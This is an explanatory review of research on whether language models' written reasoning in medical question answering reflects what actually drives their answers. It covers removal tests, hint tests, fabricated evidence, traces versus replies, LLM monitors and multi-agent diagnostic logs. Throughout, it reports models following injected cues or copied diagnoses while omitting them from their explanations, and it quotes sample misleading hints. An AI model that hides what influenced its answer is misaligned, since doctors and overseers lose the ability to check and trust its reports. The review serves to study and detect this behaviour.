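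The 98.5% figure overstates the agreement because it includes questions that a clinician called ambiguous. Both clinicians said the answer was plainly unchanged in only 60.4% of cases. The stricter clinician also judged 27% of the edited questions invalid, so some reasoning chains may have failed to follow edits that made little clinical sense.

The clinicians also looked at 75 cases in which a model had changed its answer after an edit. One considered the change harmful in 17% of cases and the other in 33%, and both considered it harmful in ten cases (13%). The sample is small, but it shows that some of these changes would matter to patients.

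#### Decorative is not the same as unfaithful

Xu and colleagues call a reasoning chain decorative if it does not cause the final answer. To be unfaithful, a chain must also misdescribe what did cause the answer. Suppose a model recognises sepsis at once from the fever, the blood pressure and the recent surgery, and then writes down those three reasons. The chain is decorative because it came too late to affect the answer, but it is not unfaithful because it describes the causes correctly. Xu and colleagues add that a decorative chain may still help a reader check the answer, and their tests do not show that the chains mislead anyone.

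Xu and colleagues' results apply mainly to small models. The 11 open models had between 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the two trained for reasoning had 8 billion each. For GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, they stored only the answer letters, so they could not calculate a decoupling rate. They also did not test these three models without reasoning. The claim that closed models behave the same way is therefore based only on their answers.

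Rewording the instructions does not easily make answers depend on the written reasoning. Xu and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B that the final answer letter must follow from the written steps, but the models' answers were no better at distinguishing edits that changed the clinical facts from edits that did not.

### Removing the reasons a model cites

Another test is whether the findings a model cites as reasons affect its answer, which is closer to what a doctor wants to know. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six models 150 MedQA questions and had each model name the clinical concepts behind its answers. They then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again, counting the concept as causal if the answer changed. Only 23.3% of the cited concepts were causal by this measure. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi,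 Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on three commercial models and found that only about 10% of reasoning steps passed.

Bolla and colleagues work through the case of a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. Her mother took lithium during pregnancy and had a history of alcohol use disorder. The question asks which further finding is most likely. GPT-4o-mini chose option A, a low level of parathyroid hormone, on the grounds that the baby has DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder that affects the heart, the palate and the parathyroid glands. It cited five concepts:

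| Cited concept | Where it appears in the printed case | Answer after removal | Counted as causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congenital dysmorphic features | Small jaw, cleft palate | Unchanged | No |
| Cardiac anomalies | Single overriding vessel | Changed to B | Yes |
| Maternal substance use | Lithium, alcohol | Unchanged | No |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Nowhere | Changed | Yes |
| Hypoparathyroidism | Only as option A | Changed | Yes |

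Three of the five concepts changed the answer, so the chain scores 0.60. Bolla and colleagues call the other two rationalisations after the fact.

That underrates the small jaw and the cleft palate. DiGeorge syndrome remains a reasonable diagnosis without them if the heart defect is still in the question, and a paediatrician might give the same answer. She would still be right to name them as reasons when they are present. A better test would also remove related findings in groups.

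The score for DiGeorge syndrome may be too high. The question probably never names the syndrome, since that is the diagnosis the model has to work out, though Bolla and colleagues print a shortened version of the case and the full text may name it. If it doesn't, there was nothing to remove, so the model received the same question twice and changed its answer by chance.

In a separate experiment, Bolla and colleagues reworded the newborn's case in three ways without altering any clinical detail, and GPT-4o-mini changed its diagnosis for one of the three versions. The heart defect may therefore have passed the removal test only because removing it changed the wording of the case.

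Chance could explain much of the result for some models. Bolla and colleagues asked every question ten times without edits. OpenBioLLM-8B gave the same answer in only 73% of runs, so roughly a quarter of its answers would differ with no concept removed, compared with the 28% that changed when one was removed. MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, gave the same answer in 96% of runs, and removing a concept changed 23% of its answers, so chance cannot explain most of those changes. This comparison assumes that both experiments used the same settings. The obvious correction is to subtract the rate at which answers change without edits.

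Bolla and colleagues found that cited concepts were causal 39.8% of the time when the model's answer was wrong and only 21.2% when it was right. They call this the correctness paradox and suggest that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. Instability may also explain it, because models tend to give unstable answers to questions they get wrong, and an unstable answer changes after almost any second query. The score was highest on the questions where a model's ten answers disagreed most, which fits this explanation. Both explanations could be partly true, and the published figures don't show how much each contributes.

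#### Agreement between models

Two models can give the same answer while citing mostly different concepts, so a hospital may not avoid these problems by trusting answers on which two models agree. Bolla and colleagues compared all 15 pairs of their six models. They measured overlap as the number of shared concepts divided by the number of distinct concepts across both lists, so two lists of five with one concept in common score 1 in 9, or 11%. On average, a pair gave the same answer to 81% of the questions, but their lists of cited concepts overlapped by only 8.8%. MedGemma and MiniMax-M2.5 agreed on 94% of answers, with an overlap of 9.3%.

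The low overlap between different models' concept lists is weak evidence that they reason differently, although Bolla and colleagues conclude from it that models can agree on an answer without agreeing on the reasons. Overlap was no higher between ten runs of the same model, at only 3% to 14%. Much of the difference is probably wording, such as "cardiac anomalies" in one list and "heart defect" in another. GPT-4o-mini's concept lists overlapped by only 13% between runs, but its full explanations, which a program compared by meaning, had a similarity of 0.89 out of 1. Two models that agree on an answer may still share the same mistaken shortcut.

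### X-rays and patient records

Scans and real records are messier than exam questions, which contain little except the clues needed to answer them. In *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) tested six models that answer questions about chest X-rays. They made controlled changes to either the text or the image and used an automated evaluator to score whether the explanations were clinically accurate, identified what influenced the answer, and expressed the right degree of confidence.

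The evaluator agreed with radiologists about as well as they agreed with one another in a four-person reader study, though hardly at all on confidence. The proprietary models scored 25.0% on identifying the influence and the open models 1.4%, even though some open models answered just as accurately. A hospital that compared only accuracy would have missed this difference. Text cues also affected the explanations more than image cues did. This is a particular concern in radiology, because an explanation may reflect a suggestion in the referral note more than the scan.

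*Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared accuracy with and without step-by-step reasoning on 87 tasks drawn from health records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. Of 95 models, 82 (86.3%) did worse when told to reason step by step. Stronger models lost less, with GPT-4o falling by 3.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 1.6. The 13 models that improved gained at most 2.2 points.

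The losses were larger when the reasoning was longer, and smaller when it stayed close to the medical concepts in the record. These are correlations, but they are consistent with each additional sentence being another chance to introduce an error. Many of the tasks also require little reasoning, because they consist of finding and labelling information, such as the drugs in a discharge letter. For such tasks, a hospital that asks for written steps to make a model more transparent may make it less accurate. Wu and colleagues did not test whether the steps were faithful.

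### Harder questions and newer models

Medical exam questions may be poorly suited to testing whether reasoning affects the answer, because they are easy for many models. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this idea outside clinical care with three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, changed one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. Some changes were blunt, such as a confident statement that a wrong option was correct.

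Gemma-2-9B gave a wrong answer in 3.9% of these trials on school mathematics, 22.3% on a broad set of exam questions and 40.9% on a set of difficult reasoning puzzles. Its accuracy without interference was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9% respectively. The gap between the exam questions and the puzzles remained clear when both received the same kinds of edit, so the severity of the edits does not explain it. The model's answer depended more on the written steps when it was less able to solve the problem unaided.

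If this holds in medicine, a doctor learns little by checking the reasoning for a textbook case, where the model would probably have been right without it. Checking is more useful in a difficult case, because a false step is more likely to produce a false answer. Bolla and colleagues found a similar pattern, with more causal concepts on harder questions. However, they had only 23 hard questions, and unstable answers could have contributed to the result.

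Difficulty does not always have this effect. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave two small models chains of two to six made-up facts to look up in order. As the chains grew longer, the share of steps that mattered fell from 68% to 30% for the smaller model but stayed between 75% and 79% for the larger one.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also checked the corruption test against a more direct method. While the model was writing a step, they replaced its internal activity at that point with activity recorded when the step had a different value. A step passed if the model then gave the exact answer implied by that other value. In the larger model, 76.9% of steps passed, compared with 88.2% when they edited the text. Editing text can therefore exaggerate a step's role, perhaps because the model rereads the altered text and adjusts to it. Redundant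 clues bias the result in the other direction, so a figure such as 10% or 23% depends on the method as well as the model.

A single trace may also contain both steps that drive the answer and steps that don't. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured how likely several reasoning models were to give each answer after every step of their traces. After changing guesses, the models often settled on a stable answer in a single step, well before the trace ended, and later steps had no effect on the answer. Stopping at that point shortened the traces by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy. In a long medical trace, the differential diagnosis near the beginning might drive the answer, while the double-checking at the end does not affect it.

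#### What is known about frontier reasoning models

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, come closest to testing the models that hospitals can buy. They removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On 486 medical questions, removing a sentence changed Claude Opus 4.6's answer less than 2% of the time. On MedQA, it changed the answer 24% of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini and 48% of the time for Grok-4 in its reasoning mode. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most frontier models produce decorative reasoning. They also conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which rewards a model for good results, makes the steps matter.

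The low figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is plausible and agrees with the other medical studies. The high figures are less reliable, because several results suggest that the scoring counted failed replies as changed answers. When Basu and Chakraborty showed o4-mini a single step of its reasoning about whether a film review was positive or negative, it gave its original answer only 1.6% of the time, though guessing between the two options would have matched it about half the time. Kimi-K2.5 scored 3% on the same task when it had to answer without reasoning, also far below chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 42% on MedQA in their study and 89% in the study by Afolabi and colleagues. The claim about reinforcement learning relies on some of these doubtful figures, and Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that the maker of Grok-4 has not disclosed how it trained the model.

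These figures also may not describe the full reasoning trace, because customers of the large commercial providers can remove sentences only from the visible response or a summary. The provider could corrupt the raw trace and publish the result, and a hospital can ask for that before it buys. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are the newest models in any of these studies, and their makers have since released stronger ones. If models rely less on written steps as questions become easier for them, a newer model's reasoning may affect its answers on routine cases less than these figures suggest, but may still matter a great deal on cases that are hard for it.

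A hospital can edit questions without the provider's help. It could take 100 of its past cases, with names removed, and give each one to the model ten times unchanged to see how often the answer varies. It would then remove the findings that the model cites, one at a time and in related groups, and count an effect only if the answer changes more often than it did without edits. Basu and Chakraborty estimate that their test costs one or two dollars per model and task. Paying a clinician to check that each edited case still makes sense would cost far more.

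## Testing whether a trace discloses what influenced the answer

A model can give relevant reasons for its answer and still leave out the one that decided it. Suppose a colleague wrote "Diagnosis: dehydration" in the notes of the woman with suspected sepsis before her lactate result came back. The language model reads the notes and answers "dehydration", citing her fast pulse, low blood pressure and confusion. All three fit dehydration, but if the colleague's note decided the answer, the doctor can't tell that from the reply.

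Removing the cited findings one at a time would not reveal the note's influence, because the model never cited it. A *hint test* instead adds a known influence. The tester asks a question, then repeats it with a misleading cue, such as "The correct answer is C" when C is wrong. If the model changes its answer to C, the tester checks whether its explanation mentions the cue.

*Uptake* is how often the model gives the cued answer, compared with how often it does so without the cue. *Disclosure* is how often the explanation mentions the cue. In an invented test of 100 questions, the model chooses C four times without the cue. With the cue, the results are:

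| What the model does with the cue | Questions | Explanations that mention the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Moves to C | 60 | 15 |
| Chooses C, as it did before | 4 | 0 |
| Chooses another answer | 36 | 27 |

Uptake is 64% with the cue and 4% without it. Disclosure is 25% among the 60 answers that changed and 42% among all 100 explanations. The share of all questions on which the answer changed *and* the explanation mentioned the cue is 15%. The studies below use all three measures of disclosure, so their percentages are hard to compare. The 25% is the most relevant to a doctor because it covers the cases in which the cue did harm.

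### Three commercial models

Afolabi and colleagues ran a hint test on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 with 100 MedQA questions. They added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" and asked for two to four sentences of reasoning with each answer. Wrong hints had these effects:

| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Accuracy with a wrong hint | Followed the wrong hint | Acknowledged the hint |
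|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

Correct hints raised accuracy to 99% or 100%, and none of the 300 explanations that followed them acknowledged the hint. Claude acknowledged wrong hints more often, but it was about as likely to follow them when it did (41 of 51 cases) as when it did not (39 of 49). Disclosure therefore helps only if somebody reads the explanation and acts on it.

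The zeros may slightly understate how often the models mentioned the hint. A program searched the explanations for phrases containing the word "hint", so it would have missed "as the question indicates, B". It also searched only the visible explanations, and the models' withheld traces may have mentioned the hint more often. Following the hint can be reasonable, since a person who writes "the correct answer is B" may well know the answer, but the explanation still shouldn't present B as a purely medical conclusion.

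The same team also tried a subtler cue, showing the models three worked examples in which the correct answer was always option B, much as Turpin's team had done with older models. When the correct answer to the real question was not B, the models chose B in only one or two cases out of 100. No explanation mentioned the position, but the position had hardly any influence to disclose. A disclosure rate therefore means little unless the tester also knows how often the cue changed the answer.

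#### How "net flip" can be negative while accuracy falls

In Afolabi and colleagues' removal test, each model listed up to five steps and copied a phrase from the question to support each one. The researchers replaced one phrase at a time with a redaction marker and asked the question again. Between 10% and 12% of these removals changed the answer, depending on the model.

They also calculated a *damage rate*, the share of removals that spoiled an answer that had been right, and a *rescue rate*, the share that corrected an answer that had been wrong. "Net flip" is damage minus rescue. It was negative for all three models, and they concluded that removing steps improved answers more often than it harmed them. Converting the rates into numbers of questions shows the opposite:

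| Model | Right at first, of 100 | Damage rate | Right answers lost | Rescue rate | Wrong answers corrected | Right after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92 | 5% | 4.6 | 31% | 2.5 | 90 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86 | 11% | 9.5 | 14% | 2.0 | 78 |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 89 | 9% | 8.0 | 22% | 2.4 | 84 |

ChatGPT-5 lost 5% of 92 right answers and corrected 31% of eight wrong ones, so its accuracy fell by about two points. The two percentages can't be subtracted directly, because the damage rate is a share of the right answers and the rescue rate is a share of the wrong ones. The paper's text puts Claude's loss of accuracy at one point, but its table puts it at eight, which is the figure consistent with Claude's damage and rescue rates.

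A negative net flip is poor evidence of unfaithful reasoning, because the rescue rates depend on 8 to 14 questions per model and wrong answers tend to be unstable even when nothing has been removed.

#### What physicians and laypeople thought

Five physicians and ten laypeople also rated the three models' answers to 30 questions from r/AskDocs, a public medical forum, without knowing which model wrote each answer. On a five-point scale, the physicians' average ratings ranged from 3.49 for Gemini to 4.03 for ChatGPT on accuracy, and from 2.98 to 4.19 on completeness. The laypeople's ratings for trustworthiness differed little between the models, ranging from 3.83 to 3.98.

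Laypeople trusted ChatGPT's answers more when the physicians rated them as more logical (a correlation of 0.50), but their trust was almost unrelated to the physicians' accuracy ratings (0.03). Laypeople also found ChatGPT's more accurate answers harder to understand. For Gemini, their trust did rise with accuracy. Some of these patterns could be due to chance, since there were many correlations and only 30 answers per model.

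The physicians' marks measure the quality of the answers, although Afolabi and colleagues describe them as measures of faithfulness. The models had written short replies to patients, and no rater could see what had produced those replies.

### Seven kinds of hint

Hints in a hospital are rarely labelled as hints. *MedOmni-45°* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven kinds of hint on 1,804 medical questions. These included a user's suggestion, a reference to a clinical guideline, a highlighted option, an answer embedded in structured data, and a claim about the model's own previous response. Each kind was used twice per question, pointing to a different option each time. Seven models produced about 189,000 responses, including those to the questions without hints.

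Disclosure depended heavily on the kind of hint. It averaged below 10% for hints that placed an answer in structured data or presented it as a previous response, although the previous-response hints rarely changed the answer. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, disclosed up to 84% of the hints that had changed its answers, while GPT-4o disclosed 20% to 30%. The two closed models, GPT-4o and o4-mini-high, resisted hints about ten percentage points more often than the open models. Ji and colleagues left o4-mini-high out of the disclosure results because it often gave no reasoning to examine.

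Their summary score is less informative. They combine resistance and disclosure into a "safety" score and plot it against accuracy, with a 45° line for models that do equally well on both. QwQ-32B came closest to the line, at 43.81°. But a model that scored 40% on both would lie exactly on the line and be useless in a clinic. Their printed formula for disclosure is also flawed because it divides by all hinted questions, so a model that never followed a hint would score zero. Their plotted results avoid this by counting only the answers that changed.

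### Bare assertions and fabricated evidence

Misleading text in a patient's record may state a conclusion or give a false reason for one. In *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) built a large collection of false reasons, each supporting a particular wrong answer, and had 14 clinicians from seven countries review the material. Across 11 model configurations, the false reasons cut average accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0%. Those written like formal rules lowered accuracy the most.

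In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) paired each false reason with a bare assertion of the same wrong answer for 8,627 of these questions. For the woman with suspected sepsis, the false reason might be "A lactate of 3.1 is normal two days after bowel surgery", and the assertion "The correct answer is dehydration". They also ran each question with no cue, with a true reason and with a true assertion.

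They tested three models: R1-14B, a small open model derived from DeepSeek-R1; GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI; and GPT-5.4, whose trace OpenAI withholds. To measure disclosure, they used a subset of 1,153 questions in which the cue named no source. Another language model judged whether each text mentioned the cue, and it agreed with a human reader on 97 of 100 samples.

| Model | Gave the wrong answer without a cue | With fabricated evidence | With a bare assertion | Reply mentions the evidence | Reply mentions the assertion |
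|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 12% | 63% | 73% | 90% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8% | 43% | 62% | 46% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5% | 21% | 49% | 48% | 13% |

The "wrong answer" is the one the cue supported. All three models followed the assertion more often than the evidence, with the widest gap, 27 points, for GPT-5.4. A stronger model may know enough medicine to reject a false claim about lactate, but the assertion "The correct answer is dehydration" includes no medical claim it could check.

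Chance explains little of this. When Linzmayer and Elhadad repeatedly asked R1-14B the same questions without a cue, about 20% of its right answers became wrong, but only 5% changed to the option the cue would have supported. With the cues, 69% to 86% changed to that option.

The traces of the two open models mentioned the cue in 81% to 98% of cases, compared with 7% to 90% for the three models' replies. The gap was largest for GPT-OSS-120B, whose traces mentioned the cue at least 94% of the time, while its replies mentioned the assertion 7% of the time. A user who saw only the replies would usually not have known about the influence.

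These rates include cases in which the model rejected the cue. Linzmayer and Elhadad's counts also give rough rates for just the answers that the cue corrupted. When fabricated evidence misled GPT-5.4, its reply repeated the false claim about 95% of the time, but when an assertion misled it, the reply mentioned the assertion only about 16% of the time.

The judge counted a false claim as disclosed even if the model presented it as its own knowledge, so the 95% doesn't measure how often the model revealed the claim's source. The doctor might read "A lactate of 3.1 is normal after bowel surgery, so dehydration is more likely" with no sign that the claim came from a document. She can still catch the error if she knows about lactate. But if an assertion influences the reply without being mentioned, she sees only a selective reading of true findings, with no false statement to catch.

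#### Where such cues come from

In ordinary care, cues arise without anyone planting them. Linzmayer and Elhadad give the example of a mistaken diagnosis that staff copy from one progress note to the next until it reads as confirmed history. If the entry records no findings and no author, it closely resembles their cue that asserts an answer without evidence or a source, which models often followed and seldom mentioned. An outdated guideline retrieved by the software is more like fabricated evidence, because it supplies a wrong reason. A patient who says she is sure she is only dehydrated supplies an assertion with a source.

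How much an assertion swayed GPT-5.4 depended on its source. The model's choice of the wrong answer rose by 71 points when the assertion was attributed to an authority, such as a guideline, by 53 when it had no source, and by only 4 when it was attributed to the patient. Ji and colleagues, however, found that guideline hints did the least harm to their models. The two studies used different wording and models, so a hospital cannot assume that either result applies to its own software.

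Real records are also messier than these experiments, which put a single false sentence directly after the answer options. A copied diagnosis may be one line among hundreds, which could weaken its effect, or it may appear in ten notes, which could strengthen it. It may also be correct. Doctors routinely rely on earlier diagnoses, and a model that ignored them would be worse. The doctor should be able to see in the reply that the model relied on an earlier diagnosis, so that she can check who made it and on what grounds.

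### Where the cue enters the reasoning

Some traces end at the cued answer without ever mentioning the cue. Either the cue shaped the reasoning, or the model reasoned as usual and switched at the end. Linzmayer and Elhadad distinguished these with a method from Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, which they applied to 40 such traces from R1-14B, 20 for each kind of cue:

1. Take a trace that the model wrote after seeing the cue, and cut it off after the first four sentences.
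2. Put those sentences under the same question *without* the cue.
3. Let the model continue from there to an answer, 30 times, and count how often it gives the cued answer.
4. Repeat with the first eight sentences, then the first twelve, and so on to the end.

The cue is no longer in the question, so if the cued answer becomes more common, the transplanted sentences must be the cause. Suppose the model answers "dehydration" in 10% of runs when it reasons from scratch, and in 60% when its reasoning starts with eight sentences about the woman's dry mouth and fast pulse. Those sentences transmitted the cue's effect, although they never mention the cue.

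With fabricated evidence, the cued answer typically reached 50% about 35% of the way through the trace, compared with 72% for a bare assertion. Fabricated evidence seems to redirect the medical argument early, whereas a bare assertion seems to have most of its effect near the conclusion. Linzmayer and Elhadad also took 40 other traces in which the model had resisted the cue and placed their opening sentences after the question with the cue included. The shift again came earlier for evidence, with the cued answer falling to 50% at 29% of the way through, compared with 55% for assertions.

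The late rise for assertions may not result from the model being misled, because models often commit to an answer late even when no one has misled them. Linzmayer and Elhadad had no matching set of ordinary traces to compare. They also chose questions on which the cue had a strong effect and studied only one small model. Still, the method shows that a trace can carry an influence it never mentions, which bears on a dispute about what the hint test measures.

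### Whether an unmentioned cue proves unfaithfulness

Researchers commonly label an explanation unfaithful if a hint changed the answer and the explanation does not mention it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that such an explanation may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. A few sentences cannot list everything that affected a large computation, so they may describe part of it correctly and omit the rest.

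Zaman and Srivastava gave hints to three small models on science and general-knowledge questions. At least 80% of the explanations failed the hint test in every setting. In one follow-up test of the failed explanations, replacing the whole explanation with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one. The explanations had therefore contributed to many of the answers, even though they omitted the hint.

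They also separated two ways a hint can affect an answer. To measure the *direct effect*, they added the hint to the question but kept the explanation the model had written without it. To measure the *indirect effect*, they removed the hint but kept the explanation the model had written under its influence. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, which means that part of the hint's influence passed through the written explanation.

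This is good evidence that the explanations affect the answers. It is weaker evidence that they are faithful, because a text can affect an answer and still misrepresent where the answer came from. For example, a copied diagnosis might lead a model to write a one-sided case for dehydration and then rely on that text for its answer. The doctor reading it wouldn't learn that the process began with the copied diagnosis.

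Zaman and Srivastava also generated many explanations per question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* explanations would mention the hint. For one model, with the professor's opinion as the hint, this chance rose to nearly 90% at 16 explanations. They take this as a sign that a single explanation often leaves out something the model could have reported. But if a model mentions the hint with probability *p* each time, the chance of at least one mention is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance can therefore reach 88% over 16 explanations even if the doctor, who reads only one, has a one-in-eight chance of seeing the hint mentioned.

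Repetition hardly helped the small models when hints were hidden in formatting or data tags. Zaman and Srivastava accept that explanations are sometimes unfaithful. They also report that the language model they used to detect mentions of the hint was inaccurate. Only 36% of the mentions it flagged were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. When they repeated two of their tests on explanations that contained none of the hint's words, their conclusions held.

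Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but they consider any notable amount dangerous. They cite an experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged an injected answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. They also caution against relying too much on a high score, because a model may mention the hint and still include steps in its explanation that had no effect on the answer.

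Much of this disagreement is about definitions. Barez and colleagues count an explanation as unfaithful if it omits a causally important factor, and a hint that reverses the answer is surely such a factor. Zaman and Srivastava ask whether the reasons the model did state match its computation, which the hint test cannot determine.

The stricter definition is the right one for checking a recommendation at the bedside. Calling an omission incompleteness does not help a doctor who needs to know that an old note decided the answer. Zaman and Srivastava's point matters more to a researcher or a safety committee, who should not conclude from a failed hint test that the stated findings had no influence on the answer.

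Each test is also narrow. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) points out that testers must design a hint test for one particular shortcut, so a model that discloses the hint "The correct answer is C" may not disclose the influence of a patient's race or an old diagnosis. Hints may also be an unusually hard case for explanations, because a model needs no reasoning to copy an answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform well.

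### Catching corrupted answers when the trace is withheld

A hospital could have a second language model read every explanation and flag those that outside influence seems to have shaped. Linzmayer and Elhadad tested such a monitor. It saw the original case without the cue, plus either the trace or the reply, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that something other than the clinical evidence had steered the answer. They set the alarm threshold so that it flagged 5% of the answers given without a cue, and counted how many corrupted answers it caught:

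| Text that the monitor read | Caught with general instructions | Caught with a list of warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B trace | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-OSS-120B reply | 9% | 23% |
| R1-14B trace | 18% | 41% |
| R1-14B reply | 18% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 reply | 11% | 19% |

The list of warning signs included appeals to a source that the case did not contain and conclusions that went beyond the reasoning. Linzmayer and Elhadad developed the list from the same data they tested it on, so 78% is probably optimistic for new cases. The monitor also had the advantage of reading a clean copy of the case. In a hospital, it would read the same notes as the model, including the copied diagnosis. Even with the list, corrupted answers were harder to catch when the text did not mention the cue.

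Even the best result would mean so many false alarms that staff would soon stop reading the alarms. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 answers are corrupted. A monitor that reads GPT-OSS-120B's traces would catch about 16 of them and also flag 49 sound answers, so roughly one alarm in four would be real. A monitor that reads only GPT-5.4's replies would catch about four, and one alarm in 13 would be real.

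Because the large commercial providers withhold full traces, their customers have to rely on the reply or a summary, which can leave out much of what the trace discloses. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared traces and answers in 12 open models and counted how often an influential hint was acknowledged in the trace but not in the answer. The figure ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. For GPT-OSS-120B, 93% of traces contained a word referring to the hint, but none of the 819 answers did.

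Commercial summaries might include some of what the replies omit, but none of these experiments tested them. A hospital can test them by adding a wrong diagnosis to the notes of 100 past cases and checking whether the summary mentions that diagnosis when the answer changes. If the summaries fail this test, the hospital can ask the provider for access to the traces, or choose an open model and keep the traces itself.

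The software can also look for the influence without reading any explanation, by running each live case with and without the earlier diagnoses in the notes. If the answers differ, it can show the doctor both, along with the date and author of the diagnosis that made the difference. Some answers will differ by chance, so the software should run each version a few times before alerting the doctor. This takes several queries per patient and catches only influences that someone thought to remove, but it works even when the provider discloses nothing.

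## How multi-agent discussion works and what record it leaves

A single reply usually supports one answer. If a language model gave some weight to a heart attack in the woman with suspected sepsis, a reply about her bowel may not mention it. In a multi-agent discussion, the software has the model write competing diagnoses in separate messages and stores them, so the doctor has more to check.

### One case from start to finish

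Wang and Yang (2026) describe a recent version of the procedure in *MediHive*. The software posts the case to a shared log. Each agent, which can be a separate call to the same language model, proposes a specialty for itself, reads the other proposals and adjusts its own to reduce the overlap. In their example, the patient is an 83-year-old woman with pain in the lower left abdomen. One agent starts as a gastroenterologist, then narrows its role to colorectal disorders because another agent is already covering the patient's age.

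Each agent next writes an opinion, with an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, before it sees the others' opinions. If too few agents agree (the suggested threshold is 80%), they debate for a fixed number of cycles. With three agents, one dissenter is enough to start a debate. An agent can attack another's argument, defend its own or propose a combined answer, but it can't change its formal answer until the next stage, when each agent reads the whole log and submits a revised answer and confidence. This stage can repeat, and a vote weighted by confidence then decides the result.

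For the woman with suspected sepsis, an invented record might contain these entries:

| Stage | Entry in the record | What the doctor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | A surgeon, an intensive-care doctor and a cardiologist | Whether the case needs a specialty that is missing |
| First opinions | The surgeon suspects sepsis from a bowel leak (confidence 0.8), the intensive-care doctor agrees on sepsis (0.9), and the cardiologist suspects a heart attack (0.6) | The findings that each one cites, against the patient's notes |
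| Exchange | The intensive-care doctor objects that a heart attack would not usually cause a temperature of 38.4 °C, and the cardiologist points out that nobody has measured her troponin | The medical claim, against her own knowledge, and the missing test, against the laboratory system |
| Revision | The cardiologist changes to sepsis (0.7), citing the fever | That the answer changed here, but not that the fever changed it |
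| Vote | Sepsis wins by 2.4 to 0 | The arithmetic |

Troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. The doctor can order a troponin test at once, and the test is worth ordering whatever led the model to mention it. The confidence figures are much less useful to her. Wang and Yang say that theirs are the model's ratings of its own confidence, not statistical probabilities, yet these ratings decide the vote. A vote before the revision would have gone to sepsis by 1.7 to 0.6. A doctor who sees only the final count would not know that one agent had disagreed.

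### Who speaks, who decides and what is stored

Other systems divide the work differently. MedAgents, the role-playing panel from 2023, has its specialists revise a joint report until they all approve it. *MDAgents* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2024) first rates how complex a question is and convenes a team only if it seems hard enough. *ReConcile* (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023), built for general reasoning rather than medicine, has models from different companies debate one another. MAC (multi-agent conversation) adds a supervisor to a group of doctor agents. Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) also chooses which tests to order.

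| Design | Who writes the messages | Who settles the answer | What the record can contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgents | Specialist roles chosen for the case | A final step that reads the approved report | Each analysis, the joint report and its revisions |
| MDAgents | One agent or a team, depending on the question | The single agent, or a final agent that reads the team's work | A discussion, but only for harder questions |
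| ReConcile | Different companies' models | A vote weighted by confidence | Each model's answer, explanation and confidence in every round |
| MAC | Doctor agents and a supervisor | The supervisor | The conversation and the supervisor's conclusion |
| MediHive | Agents that choose their own roles | A vote weighted by confidence | A timestamped log that agents can add to but not rewrite |
| MAI-DxO | One model in five roles | The panel, by consensus | The questions, tests, results and changing list of diagnoses |

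A doctor can check a vote by recounting it. A supervisor agent's conclusion can't be recounted because it is another text written by a language model, but she can compare it with the earlier messages to see whether it left out an objection. If the agents run on a commercial reasoning model, the log may contain only their visible responses and not their reasoning traces.

### Microsoft's simulated panel

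MAI-DxO is the best-known of these systems. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested the first published version on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The panel begins with a summary of two or three sentences and must request any further findings from a separate model that holds the case file. At the end, another model compares the panel's diagnosis with the published one, and the software adds up what the tests would have cost.

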